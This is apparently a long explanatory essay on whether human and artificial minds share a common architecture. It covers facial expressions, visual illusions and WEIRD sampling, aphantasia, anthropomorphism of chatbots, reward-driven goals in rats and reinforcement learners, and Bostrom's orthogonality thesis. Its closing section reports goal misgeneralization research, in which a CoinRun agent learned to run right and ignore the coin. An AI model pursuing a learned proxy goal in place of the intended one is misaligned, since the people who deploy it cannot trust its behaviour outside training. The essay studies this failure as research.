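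Alan Cowen and colleagues found more support for universality in 2021, using a much larger sample. They trained a neural network to detect 16 kinds of facial expression and ran it on six million online videos from 144 countries. Another program classified what was happening in each video, such as a wedding, a sports match or a firework display. Expressions tended to accompany the same kinds of occasion around the world, and the researchers estimated that 70% of the pattern was common to 12 world regions.

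The 70% refers to the pattern of associations across millions of clips, not the share of people who make the expected face, so Cowen's result is compatible with the variety that Barrett describes. The result also has two weaknesses as evidence of a shared design. The network learned from labels supplied by English-speaking raters in India, so it applied one set of categories to every country. People who post videos online have also seen other people's videos, which is the kind of exposure Ekman went to New Guinea to avoid.

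People in different cultures can express emotion very differently even if the underlying psychological mechanism is the same. Ekman explained many such differences by "display rules", which people learn as they grow up, about when and to whom they may show a feeling. In one of his studies, Japanese and American students made similar faces while they watched unpleasant films alone, but the Japanese students smiled more when an experimenter sat with them. The two groups seem to share a mechanism that produces different expressions depending on the display rules they have learned. But a researcher can invoke a display rule after any failed prediction, so the explanation is convincing only with a comparison like the one between watching alone and watching in company.

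Display rules don't explain the Trobriand results very well, because they govern what people show, and the Trobrianders were judging photographs. Everyone could still inherit a tendency to gasp in certain situations, while different communities learn different meanings for a gasp. On present evidence, people seem more likely to share a set of facial movements loosely linked to emotion than a fixed code that everyone can read.

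### The illusion and the WEIRD critique

In the Müller-Lyer figure, a line looks longer if the fins at its ends spread outwards and shorter if they fold back to make arrowheads. The lines still look unequal to people who have measured them and found them equal. Pylyshyn and the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the illusion as evidence that vision works independently of what people know.

Segall, Campbell and Herskovits reported in *The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception* (1966) that not everyone sees the Müller-Lyer illusion. They and their collaborators tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups, mostly in Africa. Each person said which line was longer in 12 versions of the figure, which varied the real difference in length. Europeans and Americans made the most errors in the direction of the illusion. Segall and colleagues suggested carpentry as the cause. Outward fins resemble the far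 corner of a room, where the walls meet the floor and ceiling, while arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building seen from outside. People who grow up among such corners would learn to treat the finned line as further away, and therefore as larger than it appears.

In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) used the Müller-Lyer illusion as their first example of a much wider problem. American undergraduates judged the two lines equal only when the line with arrowheads was about a fifth longer, whereas San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. If vision varies this much, they argued, psychologists cannot assume that anything else is constant. Yet psychologists had studied almost only people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. In leading journals from 2003 to 2007, 68% of participants came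 from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which have 12% of the world's people. *Global minds and local contexts* reports that the American share was still 67% a decade later.

Henrich and colleagues did not reject psychic unity and, citing Brown, expected a full count to find many similarities between peoples. But they argued that nobody could say which features of the mind all peoples share while nearly all the experiments used one unusual group. They also left customs such as dancing and cooking out of their review, because the presence of a custom does not identify the mental process behind it. Their objection to narrow sampling does not depend on the Müller-Lyer illusion. It also applies to any comparison of a machine with "human" performance if the humans were all students at American universities.

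### Guppies, newly sighted children and missing Zulus

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the Müller-Lyer illusion is almost certainly not a product of culture, partly because other animals seem to see it too. In one experiment, guppies raised in a transparent tank with gravel and plants learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When they were then shown a Müller-Lyer figure with equal lines, they went to the line with outward fins. Pigeons, parakeets, horses and bearded dragons also respond as if they saw the illusion, although a study of pet dogs, which live in carpentered surroundings, did not find it.

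The illusion does not require vision. Blindfolded people who trace raised lines with a finger feel it about as strongly as sighted people see it. By touch, the two lines seem equal when one is actually 30% longer, compared with 28% by sight. People who have been blind from birth feel it too. In another study, doctors in India removed cataracts from nine children aged 8 to 16 who had probably been blind since birth. Shortly after the eye patch came off, all nine saw the illusion in every version they were shown.

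*A Cultural Species and its Cognitive Phenotypes* (Henrich, Blasi and colleagues, 2022) had already criticised the cataract study for its tiny sample and crude measure, and because the children might have had some sight when they were younger. Amir and Firestone reply that, even with a single question each, nine children would all give the same answer by luck only once in 512 times, and that faint impressions of light and movement could hardly teach anyone about the corners of rooms. They seem right. But the 2022 paper also makes a more modest claim than the 2010 paper did, that the strength of the illusion differs between populations. The results from fish and newly sighted children cannot refute that claim, because they show only that the illusion can arise without carpentry.

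The quality of the 1966 data matters more for the modest claim, and Amir and Firestone found serious problems with those data. Segall's team excluded people whose answers suggested they had misunderstood the task, which removed more than half of some groups. One reason for exclusion was choosing the line with outward fins every time, but someone who experienced a very strong illusion would answer the same way. If nobody had been excluded, the Zulu sample would have been closer to the Western ones. One tester also admitted to an impulse to correct people who gave unexpected answers.

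The carpentry explanation also fits the data poorly. The Bété of Ivory Coast lived in rectangular houses and showed a very weak illusion, while the Zulu, most of whom lived in round huts, were slightly above average. Decades earlier, W. H. R. Rivers had found the strongest illusion among forest-dwelling Urali and Sholaga people in India, ahead of the English.

These flaws make it unclear how much the illusion varies, but they don't show that it is constant. *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation*, a recent study, found Spaniards more susceptible than Italians or Japanese. All three countries are full of right angles, so carpentry is unlikely to explain this difference either.

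It is also unclear how many mechanisms are involved. Guppies and people may make the same error because they inherited a single mechanism, or because different mechanisms happen to combine a line with its fins. Vision scientists have proposed at least half a dozen explanations of the human illusion alone, and Amir and Firestone accept that several processes may contribute. The animal evidence therefore counts strongly against a cultural origin, but it does not show which mechanisms produce the illusion.

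### Circles or rectangles

Newer studies of other illusions have found larger differences. The Coffer illusion is a pattern that most Europeans and Americans see as rows of sunken rectangular panels, though it also contains circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba from traditional villages saw only circles or saw them first. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* extends the comparison to several other figures and finds that rural Namibians often miss things that are obvious to British and American viewers, and vice versa.

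Bremner, Doherty and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Culture and the Urban Environment on the Development of the Ebbinghaus Illusion*, studied how cultural differences in an illusion develop. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it. British children clearly saw the illusion by age 7 or 8. Traditional Himba children didn't see it until 9 or 10, and from then on their illusion was weaker than the British children's. Himba adults also see it, so the environment seems to adjust the illusion rather than create it.

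Results for one illusion may not hold for another. *Acute technostress, schizotypal traits, and visual illusion perception in the general population* cites an analysis of 17 illusions in which the strengths of the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus illusions varied separately, which suggests that they depend on different processes. Not every cultural difference affects how people see illusions, either. *Do illiterates have illusions?* (2021) tested 161 people in Chennai, from complete illiterates to fluent readers, and found that literacy did not affect how they perceived illusions of shape and colour.

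*What does it mean for culture to 'shape' cognition?* (Amir and Pitt, 2026) distinguishes four possibilities. Culture may favour one mental process while an alternative remains available, permanently remove an unused alternative, create a new process, or have no effect. The Coffer result could fit either of the first two. If a Himba villager can see the rectangles after someone traces one with a finger, both groups have the same processes and differ in which one they use first. If some adults cannot see the rectangles even after training, their perceptual processes have changed. Testing only what people see at first glance cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

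### Can culture build a mental mechanism?

Reading is the clearest case of a process that culture creates. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for humans to have evolved a mechanism for reading it, yet practised readers cannot look at a familiar word without reading it. Amir and Firestone describe an illusion that depends on this skill. When the middle letters of a word are replaced with meaningless symbols, readers at a distance seem to see letters there. In a sentence about going to the doctor for something on the patient's foot, the context called for "went" in one place and "wart" in another, but readers saw "west" both times. Knowing what the sentence meant did not correct what they saw. This process is therefore a candidate for architecture by Pylyshyn's test, even though everyone who has it learned it, which shows that a mechanism can be fixed in an adult without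 being innate.

Cecilia Heyes, a British psychologist, thinks much more of the mind is like this. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that people inherit through culture some of the mechanisms they think with, as well as the material they think about. In her account, genes provide a sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and unusually powerful general abilities to learn and remember. Children then build imitation, language and "mindreading" (the ability to work out what others believe and want) through years of contact with adults who already have them.

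The main objection is that these abilities develop too early and too reliably to be learned the way reading is. Some pupils fail to learn to read even after years of teaching, whereas nearly all children learn to talk and to understand other people's beliefs without formal lessons. Henrich, Blasi and colleagues, who emphasise cultural differences elsewhere, cite evidence that mindreading appears early in life in very different societies, as we would expect if the mechanism were inherited. Children in WEIRD societies usually understand that people can have different beliefs before they understand that people can know different things, while Chinese and Turkish children learn these in the opposite order. But an inherited mechanism could produce both orders if parents draw attention to different things.

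Heyes can answer that nearly all children also grow up among people who talk about thoughts and wishes, so universal development might reflect universal teaching. Deaf adults in Nicaragua provide a rare test of this idea. Those who had grown up with an early form of a new sign language, which had few signs for mental states, did poorly on tests of recognizing that someone else holds a false belief. They improved after they learned such signs. This is good evidence that language helps people pass the test, but it does not show whether learning the signs built a new mechanism or helped people use one they already had.

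Tests of self-control raise the same difficulty. Psychologists use standard tasks to measure "executive function", which includes holding a rule in mind and suppressing a habitual response. *The cultural construction of "executive function"* reports that children with little or no schooling perform very differently from schooled children on these tasks, sometimes in kind as well as degree. Its authors assume that people in every society need some form of mental control, but conclude that the usual tasks largely measure skills that come with school, so a low score is poor evidence that a child lacks the underlying capacity.

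The dispute over Heyes's proposal also affects the genetic argument for mental unity. The six-gene calculation depends on the reshuffling of genes, which has no equivalent in cultural learning. A child can learn an entire skill from the surrounding community, so one society can have a complex mental mechanism that another lacks, even if the two don't differ genetically. Reading is one such mechanism. If mindreading and imitation are too, the genetic argument shows only that people share the equipment for building them.

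## Thinking without mental images: how people misjudge minds unlike their own

People who grow up in the same town and attend the same schools can also think differently. One of the largest differences is whether they think with mental images, and it went unnoticed for a long time because people who do and people who don't talk the same way.

In *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880), the English scientist Francis Galton described asking people to picture that morning's breakfast table and say how bright, sharp and naturally coloured the image was. He began with scientists, whom he expected to answer most accurately. Most of them protested that they saw nothing and that "the mind's eye" was only a figure of speech, and they thought Galton fanciful for taking it literally. When he put the same questions to people he met socially, many said they saw clear, coloured pictures, and they were surprised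 that he seemed to doubt it.

Galton then ranked written replies from 100 men by how vivid a mental image each described. The men near the top saw their breakfast table as brightly as if it were in front of them, while the last man remembered his table but didn't see it. The man in 89th place had only a dim image, yet he could list split herrings, rolls and faint green plates with stiff pink flowers. So a person can know what something looked like without seeing it in their mind.

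Galton's sample was largely his friends and their acquaintances, and some men without imagery never replied. He also concluded that scientists as a class have weak imagery, which now looks wrong. *Scientists are not deficient in mental imagery* (2006) repeated the survey with modern scientists and found none who lacked imagery altogether.

### Aphantasia

The neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named the condition aphantasia in 2015. The word usually means a lack of voluntary mental imagery, often lifelong, in otherwise healthy people. "Voluntary" matters because some people who cannot summon pictures still see them in dreams or on the edge of sleep, as one of Galton's correspondents did.

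Researchers mostly identify aphantasia with a questionnaire in which people imagine 16 things and rate each image from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision), for a total of 16 to 80. In combined data from 9,063 people, *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities* put aphantasia at 0.9%, weak imagery at 3.3%, and extremely vivid imagery at 6.1%. The often-quoted figure of 4% combines the first two groups. Far fewer people meet the strictest definition of aphantasia, a score of 16. In *Diversity of aphantasia revealed by multiple assessments of visual imagery*, only 2 of 2,871 people had that score, while another 103 scored between 17 and 32. Someone who rates every image as vague and dim would score 32, so many people in the 4% have some imagery.

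### Evidence beyond self-report

A questionnaire can't show whether two people mean the same thing by "vivid", so researchers have looked for effects of imagery that depend less on how people describe it.

One test uses binocular rivalry. If one eye sees a red pattern and the other a green one, people tend to see only one of them at a time. Most people are more likely to see red if they have just imagined the red pattern. *The blind mind* (Keogh and Pearson, 2018) reported almost no such effect in 15 people with aphantasia, and the same researchers' update, *Revisiting the blind mind*, supports the result with more than 50. But *Objective priming from pre-imagining inputs before binocular rivalry presentations* (Bouyer, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2025) found that the size of the effect does not predict how vivid people say their imagery is. The test may separate people with aphantasia from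 others without measuring vividness. Participants still have to say which pattern they saw, so their expectations could affect the result.

Pupil size is harder to control. Kay, Keogh and colleagues (2022), in *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*, showed people bright or dark triangles for five seconds, waited for the after-image to fade, and asked them to imagine the triangles again. In 42 people from the general population, the pupils were smaller when they imagined bright triangles than dark ones. In 18 people with aphantasia, pupil size did not differ significantly, although their pupils reacted normally to the real triangles.

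A sceptic could say that people who believe they have no imagery don't try to form any. Kay and colleagues reply that both groups' pupils widened more for four triangles than for one, and that this widening is a known sign of mental effort. That is a reasonable answer, but the effort might have gone into remembering facts about the triangles rather than trying to picture them. The groups also differed in age, and the difference between their results was much less decisive after the researchers allowed for this (p = 0.033).

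The evidence from fear is more mixed. In *The critical role of mental imagery in human emotion*, Wicken, Keogh and Pearson (2021) measured skin conductance, which tracks tiny changes in sweating, while 22 people with aphantasia and 24 without read frightening stories. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that the stories raised skin conductance in most people with imagery but not significantly in those with aphantasia, while frightening pictures affected both groups alike. This suggests that the stories frighten people partly by prompting mental images.

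People don't need mental images to react physically to an imagined threat. In a 2025 experiment reported in *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, people thought about something they had learned to fear. Those with aphantasia had a detectable skin response on about two thirds of the trials, which was not significantly different from those without it. The evidence that the groups were equal was weak, so imagery may still strengthen the reaction.

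### The same answers without the pictures

If people needed imagery to answer questions about how things look, those with aphantasia would get them wrong. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Visual mental imagery in typical imagers and in aphantasia*, tested this with ten people who had aphantasia and ten who did not. In one example, a participant in a scanner heard "beaver" and "fox", tried to picture each, and several seconds later heard "long" and chose the animal that fitted the word better. Other questions concerned the colours of fruit, the faces of celebrities, the shapes of written words and the map of France.

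The two groups were about equally accurate. People with aphantasia took 0.21 seconds longer on the imagery questions and, oddly, 0.43 seconds longer when the pictures were in front of them. The study found no evidence of a difference on questions about abstract words. Each group had only ten people, but Liu and Bartolomeo had found a similar pattern among 117 people in 2023.

Earlier studies cited by Liu and colleagues found that people with aphantasia can also do tests of visual working memory and mental rotation, in which a person judges whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. Rotation may depend more on a sense of space than on mental pictures. Keogh and Pearson's participants with aphantasia rated their spatial imagery above average but their imagery of objects far below average.

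According to *Missing images*, several studies have found that people with aphantasia recall fewer details of their own past, including times, places and emotions as well as sights.

### A setting turned down, or a different method?

On one reading of these results, everyone has the same architecture, and in aphantasia one setting is turned down. Questionnaire scores fit this reading, since they run continuously from no imagery to very vivid imagery. The scans also fit, because when people with aphantasia tried to picture something, much the same visual areas became active as in other people. The two groups differed in the link between the frontal and parietal areas, which help control attention, and the "fusiform imagery node", a small region on the left of the brain that is active whatever a person imagines. Mass General Brigham's *Exploring the neural basis of visual imagination* describes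 a 2026 study by Kutsche and colleagues, who found that brain injuries that abolish imagery affect places connected to this region. This is stronger evidence that the region matters, though people who lose their imagery through injury may differ from those who never had any.

Researchers disagree about what the remaining brain activity is. Shuai Chang and colleagues scanned the primary visual cortex, where picture-like information first reaches the cortex, and could tell from its activity what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine. UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) presents this as a sign that images form but stay unconscious. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, object that this activity did not resemble the activity during seeing, whereas in ordinary imagery it does. Their objection is strong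 because a brain can hold information about a striped pattern in many forms, and only some of them count as pictures.

The other reading is that people with aphantasia reach the same answers by a different method. Eight of Liu's ten participants described a "divide-and-label" strategy, in which they turn what they see into a list of features and consult the list later. They also said that complex or unfamiliar pictures, which should be the hardest to capture with labels, were hard to remember. *The heart's eye*, a 2025 study of romantic feelings, goes further and argues for a "qualitatively different mode of processing" in aphantasia. But it compared people at the two extremes of imagery, and a continuous range would also look like two distinct kinds in such a comparison.

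The two readings are compatible, because someone who can't form a mental picture may learn to keep a list instead. In Pylyshyn's terms, keeping the list is a skill, while the inability to form a picture may be part of the mind's architecture, because trying doesn't change it. This kind of variation also fits the genetic argument, since people can differ in degree or lack a part that others have. It is still a difference in how people think, and accuracy scores alone would not have revealed it.

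### People who report little inner speech

Many people describe their thinking as a voice in the head, but this also varies from person to person. In 2008 Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt gave 30 students beepers that sounded at random moments and asked them to note what was in their minds just before each beep. On average, the students reported inner speech at about a quarter of the beeps, and some never reported any.

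*Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan, 2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed. They were no worse at switching between tasks, although earlier researchers had thought that people do this by silently telling themselves what comes next. The difference disappeared among participants who said they had talked aloud to solve the problems, so some of them could make up for having little inner speech by talking aloud.

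### Are there psychological species?

Fost (2014), in *Are there psychological species?*, argues that some differences in how people reason go deep enough to borrow the biologist's idea of a species. The philosopher's argument depends on a distinction between differences of setting and differences of structure, which he illustrates with a simple artificial neural network. The network has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and it switches on when

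w₁x + w₂y > θ

where w₁ and w₂ are adjustable weights and θ is a threshold. Suppose we want it to switch on when exactly one input is 1. It must stay off when both are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. But then their sum exceeds θ as well, and the network also switches on when both inputs are 1. No setting of the weights works. A network with an extra layer can do the task easily.

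Fost thinks people's reasoning can differ in this structural way. For example, if a disease affects 1% of people and a test for it is right 99% of the time, then among 10,000 people, 99 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 99 of the 9,900 who are healthy. A positive result therefore means a 50% chance of illness, but many people insist the chance is 99%. Fost contrasts this with political morality. According to one well-known theory, liberals and conservatives consult the same five moral concerns but weigh them differently, which is a difference of setting rather than structure.

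The distinction is useful, but "species" is a misleading word for what Fost describes. He accepts that a student who learns the calculation above has changed species in an afternoon. His species differ mostly in learned skills, so they are not evidence against a shared mental architecture. Aphantasia is closer to a difference in architecture, but the evidence so far suggests that it is a variation within the shared one.

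### Generalizing from one example

In *Generalizing From One Example* (2009), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used Galton's survey to introduce the common mistake of treating the one mind we can examine, our own, as the model for all others. People with mental imagery had assumed that everyone had it, and people without it had assumed that nobody did. As another example, Alexander describes a noisy housemate who told him to relax, though he cannot work or sleep through noise. He in turn told her to relax about his mess, without considering that she might need tidiness as much as he needed quiet.

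Alexander's evidence is mostly anecdotal, but experiments suggest the same thing. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that over 60% of other students would agree too, while those who refused put the figure at about a third.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out that such estimates can be quite reasonable. Suppose you have no idea how common a trait is, so that every frequency from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. If you then find that you have the trait, your best estimate of its frequency becomes two thirds; if you find that you lack it, the best estimate is one third. Your own mind is a sample of only one, but it is still evidence. Galton's scientists went wrong at the next step, when they decided that people who described their mental images must be making them up.

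Dawes's defence works only if you and the others come from the same population. This condition holds reasonably well when you reason from your own mind to a neighbour's, but not when you reason to a chatbot's, where you would need some other reason to expect a resemblance.

### Why people see minds in machines

People make that inference anyway, and psychologists have a theory of when. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three factors determine how strongly someone anthropomorphizes:

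- **Available knowledge.** People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they start from that knowledge and correct it if they have better information and take the trouble to use it.
- **The wish to understand and predict.** Treating a thing as if it had intentions gives people a way to explain it, which is most tempting when it behaves unpredictably.
- **The wish for company.** People who lack human contact are more inclined to find it elsewhere.

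Experiments support the last two. Waytz and colleagues found in 2010 that people were more likely to attribute a mind to a gadget when its behaviour was hard to predict. Epley and colleagues reported in 2008 that lonely people attributed more human traits to gadgets and pets.

A chatbot engages all three factors. It produces language that people normally hear only from one another, its answers are hard to predict, and it is always available to talk. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind that fluent language creates, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They add that some of these attributions may be correct. The theory concerns why people attribute minds, and their belief can be true even when their reason for it is poor.

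A few minutes of description can also change how much of a mind people see in a chatbot. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults without expertise in AI to watch one of three videos or no video. The videos lasted under five minutes and differed mainly in whether they presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, although everyone was rating the same technology. The effect appeared again nine months later in a study with 604 people.

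The other two videos affected how much people trusted the models and how they felt about them, but not which capacities they attributed to them. In the second study, the machine video also made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. So a mechanical description can make people more careful with a chatbot even if it doesn't change their beliefs about its mind.

These ratings record what people say they believe, but people do not always reason according to their stated beliefs, as Barrett and Keil found with stories about God. For example, someone who gives a chatbot the lowest score for feelings may still hesitate to be rude to it.

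## Salt-craving rats and reward-trained programs: one architecture, many goals

People with aphantasia can reach the same answers as everyone else by a different method. Conversely, an animal can use the same machinery to pursue opposite things. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed this with rats and very salty water.

Researchers put each of 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers sometimes slid out of the wall, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube delivered a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats soon began to nibble the sugar lever and retreat from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

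After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce the signals of a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever appeared again, but no liquid followed. The rats went to it at once, sniffed it and gnawed it, although they had only ever found the solution disgusting. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase. When they tasted the solution later that day, they mostly made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when they taste sugar. Several days later, when their sodium had been restored, they were much less drawn to the lever, even though they had not tasted the 9% solution since.

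The rats' bodily state had changed, and with it the value of the lever. Their knowledge that the lever predicted saltiness had not changed, because they had no chance to learn anything new before they first approached it. If a cue's value were just a summary of its past results, the rats should have kept away, since all the past results were bad. Robinson and Berridge use a model in which, roughly,

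value now = learned value + log κ

where κ stands for the state of the body and brain. In the normal state κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value applies unchanged. If the lever's learned value is −2, a depletion that raises log κ to 5 makes it +3. The boost has to be specific to salt, or the other levers would have become more attractive too. The formula describes the reversal but leaves open how the brain matches a remembered taste to what the body lacks.

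Rats inherit an appetite for salt when they are depleted of it, as people inherit hunger. One could even say that the rats' goal never changed, because they were always trying to keep their sodium in balance. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* builds this description into a program by adding a "drive" function, which tracks how far the body is from balance, to an ordinary reinforcement learner. It is accurate to describe the goal as either changing or constant, but predicting what a rat will do about the lever requires knowing its current state.

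The reversal also has limits. In earlier experiments, salt-depleted rats did not perform actions that would have earned them salt until they had tasted it again while depleted. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue makes the difference. So even within one animal, some behaviour adjusts immediately to a new need, while other behaviour adjusts only after experience.

### Five squares in a row

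A very small program shows the separation of goal and machinery more cleanly. Imagine five squares in a row, numbered 1 to 5, with an agent on square 3. It can move one square left or right. Entering square 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the game, and no other move earns anything. The agent works out how good each square is with the rule

V(s) = max over actions of [R(s′) + 0.9 V(s′)]

Here s is the current square, s′ is the square an action leads to, R(s′) is the reward for entering it, and V is the value of a square. The factor 0.9 makes later rewards count for less. The final square has a value of 0 because nothing happens after it.

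The program starts with every value at 0 and applies the rule repeatedly. On the first pass, square 4 gets a value of 1, because a step to the right earns the reward. On the second pass, square 3 gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Square 2 then gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and square 1 gets 0.729. From square 3, in the middle, a step to the right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a step to the left is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the agent goes right.

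Now move the reward to square 1 and run the same program again.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward at square 5 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | end |
| Reward at square 1 | end | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

The values are mirror images, so the agent goes left. The rule, the factor of 0.9 and the agent's knowledge of which squares are neighbours stayed the same. An observer who knew the whole algorithm but not the location of the reward could not predict which way the agent would go.

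Raising the reward from 1 to 10 would multiply every value by ten and leave the agent's choices unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026) argue more generally in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that rewards have meaning only through the preferences they produce, so two different reward functions can express the same goal.

This agent recalculates, so it changes direction as soon as someone tells it where the reward is. An agent that had stored only the habit "go right" would have to learn again. Psychologists test animals for the same difference. If they move the water in a maze and a rat stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that the rat was pursuing a goal rather than repeating a habit.

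### One algorithm for more than 150 tasks

DreamerV3 is a far more capable reinforcement learner. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) applied it to more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and the building game Minecraft. Engineers normally have to retune a reinforcement learner for each new kind of task, but Hafner's team used the same settings throughout, and DreamerV3 matched or beat programs that specialists had tuned for particular domains.

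Dreamer consists of three neural networks. A world model learns to predict the observation and reward that will follow a given action. A critic estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each situation, as V does in the five squares. An actor chooses the actions. Dreamer uses the world model to simulate short sequences of events and trains the actor to choose actions with good results. Its discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 74% of its value, whereas with a factor of 0.9 it would count for almost nothing.

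Distant rewards matter in Minecraft, where a player must obtain a series of 12 items to reach a diamond. Dreamer found diamonds in every training run without human examples to copy. Scientific American (2025) reports that it needed about nine days of continuous play to find one, while expert players take 20–30 minutes.

Dreamer is "one algorithm" in the sense that its network design and learning method stayed the same across tasks. The researchers trained new networks for each task, so the agent that finds diamonds cannot play Atari. A shopper can want supper today and a birthday present tomorrow, but a trained Dreamer agent can't change its goal in this way. The result is good evidence that one learning design can serve many goals, but it doesn't show that one finished agent can switch among them.

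One of the team's tests suggests that much of what Dreamer learns is useful whatever the goal. Across 14 tasks, they blocked different learning signals from shaping the world model. Performance depended mostly on the signal for reconstructing the program's sensory input, and less on the signals for predicting reward. Dreamer's successor, Dreamer 4, builds on the idea that a model can learn general knowledge from videos before an agent trains inside it (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*).

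### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much more general claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent that is brilliant in this sense could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach.

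The thesis has roots in the work of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot make anyone act. Someone who believes the supermarket closes at eight will hurry there only if they want something from it. If Hume was right, greater intelligence might improve a mind's beliefs without giving it any particular desire. The salt experiment is consistent with his view, since the rats' knowledge stayed the same while their motivation reversed, but an experiment on one appetite in rats cannot show that beliefs never motivate on their own.

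Bostrom's thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have a stronger desire that overrides those beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming them. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

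Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a chosen goal. In the discussion of the post *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, one commenter accepts the thesis in principle but calls its practical version obviously false, because some combinations of intelligence and goal are much easier to build than others. These positions are compatible because a goal can be possible but very unlikely, such as a person's goal of spending a lifetime counting sand.

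In *Arguing orthogonality published form*, Stuart Armstrong tries to narrow the gap by arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist in our universe, that people who can build a human-level AI could give it any of a very wide range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. This brings the claim closer to engineering, but it still concerns what developers could build, not what their usual methods will tend to produce.

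Bostrom claims that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply this, so this claim needs separate evidence.

### Goals that a system cannot represent

The five-square agent distinguishes only its position, not fair outcomes from unfair ones, so nobody could give it the goal of sharing things fairly. Some goals can't be given even to a system that recognises every object involved. Suppose a robot puts a glove on its left hand and then one on its right, each either red or blue, and we want the gloves to match. If the reward scores each choice separately, no set of scores ranks both matching pairs above the mismatched ones. For two red gloves to outscore a red left and a blue right, a red right glove must score more than a blue one. But for two blue gloves to outscore a blue left and a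 red right, a red right glove must score less. The problem disappears if the robot records the first glove's colour and the reward can depend on that record.

Abel and Ho discuss a general theorem of this kind. For any finite task of the standard type, there is some way of dividing strategies into good and bad that no reward based only on the most recent state can express. The theorem limits which goals a particular system can have, but it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because a system with a better memory or richer concepts can have goals that a simpler one cannot.

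Goals also influence which concepts a system has. The designers of a chess program usually give it a description of the board that contains everything relevant to winning. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) points out that animals are usually given no such description, and that the distinctions they need depend on what they are pursuing at the time.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses this dependence to object to Bostrom. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so intelligence comes with values built in, and stories about a superintelligence that turns the whole Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic. The claim about built-in values is plausible for animals, which learn most about what they need. But an animal can use what it learned for one purpose to serve another. The rats learned what the lever predicted while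 they hated salt, and they used that knowledge when they craved salt. The objection is more convincing as a claim about which minds are likely to arise than about which are possible.

### CoinRun: a goal that differed from the reward

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a real error like the imaginary warehouse robot's bottom-shelf habit. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging enemies competently on the way.

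The reward was correct, but the agent had learned to move right. In the training levels, seeking the coin and simply going right look the same, so good scores could not distinguish them. Test scores can mislead too. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it avoided monsters and lava more successfully.

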